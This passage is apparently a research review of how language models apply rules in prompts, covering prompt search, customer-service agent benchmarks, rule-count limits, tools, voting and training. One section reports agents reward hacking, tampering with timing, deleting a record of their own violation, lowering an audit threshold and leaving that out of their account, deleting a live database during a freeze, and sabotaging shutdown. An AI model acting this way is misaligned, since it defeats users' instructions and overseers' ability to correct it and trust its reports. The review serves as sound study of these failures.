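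4. Pick a prompt from the pool to revise next, and start again.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average score on the validation examples.

The fourth step matters because a search that always revises the best prompt so far tends to get stuck. GEPA keeps every prompt that gets the top score on at least one validation example, unless another prompt in the pool makes it redundant. It then picks one at random to revise, favouring those with the top score on many examples. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

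One task was to answer questions that need several Wikipedia articles. After a first search, the model writes a second query. The original prompt for this step only named the inputs and the output. The prompt that GEPA found explains that the first search often covers only one part of the question and that the second query should look for what is missing. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should be for the region's population.

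### Gains from the search

The table shows scores on test questions that the search did not use. It also includes a version of Qwen3 8B that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, with the original prompts.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, original prompt | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | Qwen3 8B, trained | GPT-4.1 Mini, original prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several articles (HotpotQA) | 42 | 62 | 43 | 38 | 69 |
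| Finding articles to check a claim (HoVer) | 35 | 52 | 39 | 46 | 52 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private details (PUPA) | 81 | 92 | 87 | 79 | 94 |
| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 37 | 39 | 36 | 48 | 53 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27 | 32 | 38 | 49 | 59 |
| Varied maths (LiveBench) | 49 | 52 | 51 | 58 | 64 |
| Average | 45 | 55 | 49 | 53 | 65 |

The six searches with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. GEPA did better than reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, with between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning.

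The comparison somewhat favours GEPA, which received written comments on each failure while reinforcement learning received only a score. The training was also short; Agrawal and colleagues note that some projects use hundreds of thousands of runs. On competition maths, training gained more than twice as much as the search. The experiment shows that a good prompt can be a quick and inexpensive improvement, but not that the best prompt beats the best training.

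### Better reasoning or a clearer task

The IFBench result is the most relevant to the gap between stating a rule and applying it. IFBench questions contain explicit requirements, such as answering only with yes or no, so the model has the rule in its prompt. The test requirements differ from those in the training examples, so the search can teach general habits but not the specific rules. GEPA gained 1.7 points with Qwen3 8B and 4.9 with GPT-4.1 Mini. With 294 questions, even the larger gain could be due to chance.

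The gains were largest where the original prompt left out what the model needed to know. This fits GEPA's instructions to the model that rewrites the prompts, which are to collect specialised facts about the task as well as any strategy that works in general. In a side experiment where GPT-4o wrote programs for an unusual AMD chip, a single prompt from GEPA raised the average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4% to 27%. During the search for that prompt, feedback on failed programs could include relevant passages from technical manuals, so the prompt could supply knowledge that GPT-4o lacked.

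A test of transfer between models suggests the same. The researchers took the prompts found with Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average gain was 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from a search with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. On the questions that need several articles, the transferred prompts gained 28 points, compared with 31 from the direct search. On the two maths tests they gained only 3.3 points compared with 10, and 1.1 compared with 5.9. This may be because an explanation of the task is useful to any model, while advice on solving maths problems suits only the model that needed it. The maths differences are also small enough that chance may play a part. Because the two models are about equally old, the result does not show how well such prompts would work with a later generation.

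The same method can also search for bad prompts. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to find harmless additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The resulting prompt still described the task correctly but mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder copied from the formatting instruction instead of a number, so the trivia had not simply made the model worse at maths. The prompt without the trivia contained the same instruction but did not cause this problem.

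### Why a search gives only a lower bound

On average over the six tasks, GEPA recovered 26% of the points that GPT-4.1 Mini missed with its original prompt and 18% of those that Qwen3 8B missed. On IFBench, where the rules were already explicit, it recovered 9% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 3% for Qwen3 8B.

The best possible prompt might recover more, since the score of any prompt found is only a lower bound. That bound can be far too low. When another optimizer, MIPROv2, searched only for instructions on the questions that need several articles, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 38%, the same as with the original prompt. GEPA's instructions reached 69%, so one optimizer's failure to raise the score doesn't show that better instructions are useless for the task.

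A prompt search can lower a model's score. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score on competition maths from 27% to 20%, and a variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered the model's score on IFBench from 37% to 28%. The original prompt was still available, so these drops reflect the search methods rather than the limits of prompting.

These searches all look for one set of instructions to use on every problem. Writing new instructions for each problem may help more. In *AlgoPilot* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one trained model chooses a method for each problem and others write guidance on how to set it up. An unmodified Qwen3-8B then solves the problem. Its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 72.9% over 13 sets of problems. But some of the methods use outside programs to do the calculation, so the gain does not come from the wording of the prompt alone.

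## Observations of AI agents working under written rules

An agent has to keep following its rules throughout a task, whereas in most experiments on prompts a model only answers a question. A customer-service agent, for example, may talk to a customer, look up orders and change bookings over dozens of steps, and a rule it read at the start may apply to any of them.

### How rules reach an agent and get lost

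Companies usually put an agent's general rules in its system prompt. Longer rules may be in a policy document, which the company either copies into the system prompt or lets the agent search. Coding agents also read project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, where developers explain how to test the code or which files to leave alone. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of its prompt.

Developers intend models to give the system prompt priority, but moving rules there has had small or inconsistent effects. When Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, moved simple rules from the user's message to the system prompt, scores changed by at most half a point out of 10. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, repeated the comparison on five newer models with up to 160 rules. At 160 rules, placement affected four of them, but two did better with the rules in the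 system prompt and two with the rules in the user's message.

Models also follow rules less well as a conversation goes on. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) reviews a 2024 test in which requirements on the form of the answers accumulated over 20 turns. The share of requirements that three models met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average, so the models could follow many of the ones they had missed. In a 2026 test from the same review, models got steadily worse at following even a single rule over 50 turns.

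A demanding task can make models less likely to follow a rule. In another 2026 study that Kutomanov describes, models followed formatting rules 2% to 21% less often when they also had such a task. The rules could also make models worse at the task, and one formatting rule cut a model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 93% to 27%. Repeating the rule at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%.

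In a long task, a rule can drop out of the prompt if the agent continues from notes that omit it, and the obvious remedy is to repeat the rule. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental feature of its coding agent, Codex, that lets the model find requirements in earlier messages when its notes omit them. It also acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a user's guidance during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. OpenAI reports that Astra handles this better, but a company's launch announcement is weak evidence of how much better.

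### Customer service under a company policy

The best-known simulation of this setting is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It puts a shop's or an airline's policy in the agent's system prompt and has a second language model play the customer. The agent can search and change a database of orders or flights. A program then checks whether the final database is correct and whether the agent told the customer the required facts.

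Yao and colleagues introduced a reliability measure, pass^*k*, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent trials of a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has an average success rate of 75%, but only 15 of the 70 possible sets of four trials are all successes, so its estimated pass^4 is 21%.

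GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61% of trials on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was just under 25%. With the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail runs. In over half, the agent had given the customer wrong information or entered a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp in an exchange. In a quarter, the agent made a wrong decision under the policy. In one of these, the policy allowed only one exchange per order and required the agent to collect all the items first. The agent exchanged one item straight away, so it could not exchange the second.

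An agent can succeed without using the rules. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61% to 57%, because common sense was enough for most of the tasks. Its airline score fell from 33% to 11%, because the airline rules, such as those on baggage, are harder to guess. The airline tasks therefore measure rule-following better, although Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections to the older tasks.

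Later scores are much higher. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the second version of the benchmark, added telecom support tasks in which the customer also has to act. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.1%, so this test can no longer separate the best models. Claude Fable 5 led the airline tasks in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* (2026) with 79.9% in late October 2026, while GPT-4o scored 44% there.

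The remaining fifth of the airline tasks is hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 68%, well below some much smaller models, so the ranking is a poor guide to general ability. OpenRouter mainly uses the test to compare companies that host the same model. It points out that the model playing the customer sometimes ends the conversation too early. It adds that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the correct response is to refuse.

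In one of those refusal tasks, a customer wanted to cancel a basic economy booking, which the policy forbade because the booking was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. In one run, GPT-4o mini looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a refund of $208. In another, it cited the 24-hour rule and refused. The model could therefore recognise that the rule applied, but did not do so reliably.

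### Policies spread over many documents

Real companies rarely have one short policy. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) simulated a bank's customer-service department with 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 documents and 10 actions. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but given the card's transaction history, the policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it instead.

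The best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of trials, and no model's pass^4 was above 13.4%. Because part of the difficulty was finding the right documents, Shi and colleagues also ran a test with every document the task required in the prompt. Two reviewers had confirmed that these documents were enough to solve the task. Even then, the best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, was only 39.7%.

That result comes close to a test of a complete prompt in realistic work. About 60% of trials failed even though the prompt contained all the necessary rules. But the agent also had to work out how the rules combined, question the customer and carry out the actions in order, so not all the failures were errors in applying a rule. Newer models do better. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same bank, Qwen3.8 Max leads with a score of 51.3%, and two other models are within a point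 of it.

Tests of other office work show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that agents scored lowest on human resources (26%) and IT service (28%), which it describes as structured, policy-heavy work. They scored 58% on email tasks. The domains also differ in other ways, so the policies may not explain the whole gap in scores.

### Many rules at once

The number of rules in a prompt can matter even if each one is easy. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested this with IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. The best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. Jaroslawicz and colleagues also found a bias towards earlier instructions.

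According to Kutomanov's review, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied almost perfectly up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

This limit has since risen considerably. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026, in which the new models scored 100% with 500 words. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of 5,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, concludes that long instruction files are now practical, but acknowledges that the test measures only whether models include the words.

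Other kinds of instruction remain much harder to combine. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 requirements drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing exactly three paragraphs, or using no word longer than eight letters. The table shows the number of requirements at which a model's chance of meeting all of them first fell below 50%.

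| Model | Requirements |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 could thus include thousands of words on request but usually failed to meet seven mixed requirements together. One reason is the scoring, since a report with 99% of 5,000 requested words still lacks 50 of them and would fail if it had to be perfect. The requirements also differ, because a model can include a word wherever convenient but has to avoid a letter in every word it writes. Even when given only one of the mixed requirements, the average model met it just 71% of the time.

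Vasileva attributes the collapse to nearly independent failures, so that the probabilities of meeting each requirement multiply. The averages alone don't fit this explanation. With eight requirements, models met each one 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, a 41% rate for each requirement would mean meeting all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The gap is probably because the average combines a few strong models, which often meet all eight, with many weak ones that hardly ever do.

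Changing the prompt or procedure helped little. Telling the model to plan before writing did not change the number of requirements it could handle. Letting it correct its answer or taking the best of five attempts added only one or two.

When Eliav's lists reached 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any answer, whether the rules were in plain text, a bulleted list, prose or a table. A model can follow most rules and still rarely follow all 80. If it followed each one 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers. Following each rule 95% of the time may be good enough for style preferences, but not for actions an agent must never take.

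Instructions for real agents can be long even when they contain far fewer rules. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, some of which apply only under certain conditions. Kutomanov reports that even the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely.

Following more rules may not improve the work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared coding agents with and without project instruction files. The agents generally followed the files, but tended to solve fewer tasks with them and cost more to run. The paper concludes that unnecessary requirements made tasks harder, and recommends that developers include only minimal ones.

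### Breaking a rule to reach a goal

An agent that exchanges one item too early has misapplied its policy. An agent may also break a rule because doing so helps it finish the task or get a higher score. A clearer explanation of the rule can help an agent that misapplies it, but may do nothing for one that understands the rule and breaks it anyway.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes agents that get high scores by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program. Instead, it found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked models about this behavior, they answered that it was not what the user wanted, but adding instructions against cheating did not reliably stop it.

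Added instructions worked better on a milder problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Instructions added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Perhaps these omissions were easier to reduce because an agent can mention a missing file and still finish what it can, whereas an agent that stops cheating may lose its high score. This is only a guess, because the two results come from different models and tasks.

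Language models have shown both failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested made illegal moves while trying to work out the solution themselves. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent based on o3 that had to solve the puzzle with 8 disks. Its prompt required it to work out all the moves itself and forbade writing a program. The agent wrote a program anyway, which produced the correct 255 moves. When the game detected this and created a file recording the violation, the agent tried to delete the file.

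The prompt also told the agent that time was limited and that it should avoid overthinking. A program is the quickest way to solve the puzzle, so the agent may have given one instruction more weight than another. That could explain why it used a program, but not why it tried to remove the evidence.

A second case shows why an agent's description of its task is a poor guide to what it did. The agent was told to produce a financial audit that passed a validation check, which required at least five suspicious transactions. It lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from $10,000 to $1,000, which raised the number from two to five. Asked afterwards what its task had been, it correctly described running the audit and getting it validated, but left out the new threshold. No rule expressly prohibited the change, and the prompt had stressed the need to pass.

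### What incidents can show

The same thing can happen outside tests. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Fortune, the agent later wrote that it had panicked and had violated an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval.

This acknowledgement shows that the agent could state the rule afterwards, but it is weaker evidence that the rule influenced the agent during the deletion. An angry user's complaint usually repeats the broken instruction, which puts it back at the end of the prompt, where models are most likely to heed it. The talk of panic explains even less, since the model may only be repeating what people often say after a rash mistake.

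Incidents are also poor evidence of how often agents misbehave. Turtayev and colleagues chose their nine winning cases from 295 entries, partly because they were surprising and easy to share, and contestants could revise a prompt until the agent misbehaved. News reports also favour the most damaging cases. Calculating a rate requires counting all the runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. In one experiment that Turtayev and colleagues cite, o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. This rate applies only to one model in one artificial situation.

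A failure can be rare per task and still happen every day. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and broke an important rule in one of every 100,000, there would be about ten violations a day. Ten times as many tasks with a tenth of the failure rate would produce the same number, so a count of incidents cannot show whether agents are becoming more reliable unless the number of tasks is also known.

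## Prompting compared with tools, decomposition and training

Besides improving the prompt, developers can make a model apply a rule more reliably by giving it tools, splitting the task into many separate calls, training it further, or using a program to check its answers. Most of these methods still involve a prompt, but they differ in how much work they leave to the model.

### Several remedies on one task

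*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared several remedies on the same puzzle. Twelve models received a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and had to give a series of swaps between neighbouring items that would produce a target order. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
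|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 18% | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| Prompt to reason for longer | 19% | 29% | 36% | 40% |
| Prompt that gives the smallest number of swaps | 22% | 34% | 41% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 19% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Access to an exact solver | 78% | 90% | 94% | 93% |

The two remedies that only changed the prompt did little. Across the twelve models, asking for longer reasoning added about 1 point, which could be chance. Giving the number of swaps added 4 to 7 points, but someone has to work out that number before writing the prompt.

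The solver added more than 50 points because it found the whole series of swaps. The model only had to follow a short procedure of describing the puzzle to the solver and copying out the answer. Models still failed in 6% to 24% of cases because they made formatting and copying errors in these steps.

The comparison leaves out the most relevant kind of prompt, one that gives the model the bubble sort procedure. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and it always solves this puzzle in the fewest swaps. The fine-tuning test was also small, with one model and 5,000 worked solutions. Guo and colleagues interpret the failure of fine-tuning as a sign of an architectural limit, but acknowledge that larger models and datasets are needed to distinguish a limit of the model from a shortage of data.

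### A program instead of a list of moves

The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to the original puzzle study, Lawsen (2025) asked four models to write a Lua function that prints the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and acknowledges running too few trials for strong statistics.

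Asking a model for a program is still prompting, but it becomes tool use when a computer runs the program. A correct program shows that the model can state the algorithm precisely enough for a machine to follow, which is a stricter test than an explanation in words. The program doesn't show whether the model could carry out the algorithm itself, because the computer makes all the moves. The model may also have memorised the program, since the Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise for beginners.

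Lawsen and Zhang draw opposite conclusions from this result. Lawsen argues that the models' reasoning is intact and that they merely cut long lists short, quoting a model that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Zhang cites it as evidence that models need outside programs to execute what they can state.

Neither stopping early nor running out of tokens can explain most of the original failures. Even by Lawsen's estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before 9. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and never reached that limit.

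A better test is to have the model write out the procedure and then vary what carries it out. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, did roughly this with four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 with reasoning on, and Qwen 3 with reasoning off. Each model had five attempts at each size of puzzle, so the table gives their combined successes on the Tower of Hanoi out of 20.

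| Method | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9, 11 or 13 disks (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the moves | 20 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| List them in up to five parts, keeping notes | 20 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Write code-like instructions, then follow them | 20 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Write a Python program for a computer to run | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Models that followed their own instructions did no better overall than models that only listed the moves, while the programs worked every time a computer ran them. This is good evidence that the models knew the algorithm but failed to execute it. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different prompts and the models followed different code from the code the computer ran.

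The results on the other puzzles are less trustworthy. In River Crossing, DeepSeek-R1's programs succeeded in four of five attempts with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept the original boat sizes, but these puzzles have no solution with the original three-person boat, so either the boat was larger or the scoring was wrong. No model solved Checker Jumping by any method, even with three checkers on each side. Song and colleagues conclude that this puzzle remains out of reach, but a short search program can solve it, so the test may be faulty.

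Models can also struggle to write a working program. In Blocks World, both reasoning models wrote programs that succeeded in all five attempts at every size, while DeepSeek-V3's programs succeeded in one of five and those of Qwen 3 without reasoning in two. Each model's score was the same at every size, as one would expect if a program that works at one size works at all of them.

Zhang objects that a model has to know when to use a tool, and argues that current architectures lack this ability. The experiments above can't show whether this is true because their prompts told the models to write programs. But the o3 agent wrote a program for the 8-disk puzzle against its instructions, so at least one model has chosen the right tool without being told to.

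Tools can also make a model's explanations worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but that models relied too heavily on the tools' output and reasoned less deeply. The more often a model used a tool, the less coherent its reasoning became. This matters much more to someone who needs a proof than to someone who only needs the answer to a multiplication.

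### One step per call

Another remedy leaves every step to the model but asks for only one at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and made no errors. It works as follows:

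1. A program sends the model a prompt with the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the answer if it is too long or in the wrong format. Otherwise the answer counts as a vote.
4. The program repeats the request until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
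5. The program puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

The program therefore stores the puzzle's state between calls, although the model works out each new state. No call contains the puzzle's history beyond the previous move.

The effect of voting is easy to calculate. Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, that the votes are independent, and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa gives a series in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The original series has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. These are the odds that the vote picks the right answer, so the chance of an error on each step is

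1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*).

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle for a model that is right 99% of the time. With *k* = 1, the first answer wins, so there is no real vote.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of error per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
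| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising *k* from 3 to 4 takes about a third more calls. For this model, raising *k* by one allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success, so the number of votes per step grows very slowly with task length.

Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3, which took more than three million calls. This value of *k* was enough because GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than the model in the table. Its error rate on answers of normal length was around 1 in 1,000, and at exactly that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of no errors.

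The formula only holds if errors are independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step 60% of the time, voting with *k* = 4 lowers its chance of getting that step right from 40% to 16%. In the 20-disk run, a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to decide. The first two votes on a step were also both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent.

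Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced this problem. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers often contained confused reasoning. When a program repaired the format and kept the answers instead, both votes were wrong on more steps.

Before MAKER succeeded, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had tried a similar approach, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, but the model still failed at about 8 disks. Voting may not be the main reason for the difference. In MAKER's preliminary tests, which used no voting, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the number of disks rose. A model that makes one error per 1,000 steps would complete the 255 moves for 8 disks about 77% of the time without voting. Stating the strategy in every prompt and asking for a single move may have helped more than voting, but the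 two studies also used different models.

Each call in MAKER uses a prompt that contains a complete procedure for one step. The system as a whole is more than a prompt, because an ordinary program keeps the state, counts the votes and rejects bad answers, and people had to divide the task into steps. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, the Tower of Hanoi doesn't require this effort, because a short program solves it. They chose the puzzle as a test for longer tasks whose steps do need a language model. In early experiments, they also had models divide the multiplication of large numbers into steps themselves, and they describe the results as promising.

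### Training on combined skills

Unlike prompting, which changes the text a model reads, training changes the model's weights. It can fail by teaching the model each step of a task but not how to combine the steps.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared training on single steps with training on whole tasks. The tasks involved common ways of organising data, such as lists and search trees. A single step might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1, for a final answer of [2, 5, 4, 3].

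The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single steps and another on whole tasks, rewarding only correct final answers. Training on single steps often improved performance on those steps but did not reliably help with whole tasks. Training on whole tasks substantially improved performance on them, and the resulting model did about as well on single steps as the one trained on single steps. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern on tasks that mixed insertions with deletions.

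Both copies had the same number of training steps, so the one trained on whole tasks practised more operations. That can't fully explain why it did better, because the gap was largest on a task whose single steps all the models could already do almost perfectly. The task was to work out several branches of a tree and then merge the results. As the problems grew, the accuracy of the copy trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero, while the other copy did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

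He et al. offer two reasons for the difference. Errors accumulate over a long task, and single-step practice may rarely include situations that arise partway through one. For example, a model that has only inserted items into fresh lists has had no practice continuing with a list it has just changed.

Their work builds on a 2025 paper by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, which showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to apply one function to the result of another when it can already apply each one separately. The functions changed strings of letters. For example, if *g* puts a word in capitals and *f* moves its first letter to the end, then *f*(*g*(cat)) is ATC.

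The gains from training can extend to combinations that were not in the training data. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used string functions from Yuan's paper and found that reinforcement learning after training on worked examples substantially improved accuracy on new combinations of several lengths. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Training raised its success rate from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on problems that combined familiar features in new ways, such as a box that both rotates and moves.

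Training on short chains of problems can also improve accuracy on longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Adding pairs of problems to the training raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. He et al. trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and found gains on problems up to length 30, although accuracy fell as length increased. Imitating worked solutions was less effective here than reinforcement learning, because it did well on problems of the trained lengths but much worse on longer ones.

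Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it can fail if the model starts with almost none. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on problems that combined four string functions. Training the model first on worked examples of combined functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the training budget of the failed attempt.

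None of this training helped much when a task required a skill the model had not practised. He et al. found only modest gains on such tasks, and the model in *RL Grokking Recipe* still scored near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. Models may also need practice to combine skills they already have. In *OMEGA* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often scored above 69% on the separate maths skills it was trained on, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them.

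### Proofs that a program can check

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a checking program can recognise the right answer, the model needs to produce it only once. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500. Checking is not prompting either, though a system can add the checker's feedback to the prompt for the next attempt.

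Mathematical proofs suit this approach. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, has certified the proof, and that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

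A proof is a compositional task in which one false step can spoil the result. This proof therefore counts against any claim that language models cannot reason compositionally, including Zhang's view that they "lack the architectural scaffolding for principled, compositional reasoning". Zhang could reply that the view concerns models without tools, and this system had search and checking. But a checker can only reject bad steps, and the system still had to find good ones for an unsolved problem.

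The proof doesn't show how often the model applies a rule correctly, because the finished version leaves out the failed attempts. Some tasks also can't allow for failed attempts. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong booking does harm the first time. A program could block that action in advance if the rule is as simple as a 24-hour limit, but it would have more trouble with a rule that depends on what the customer meant.
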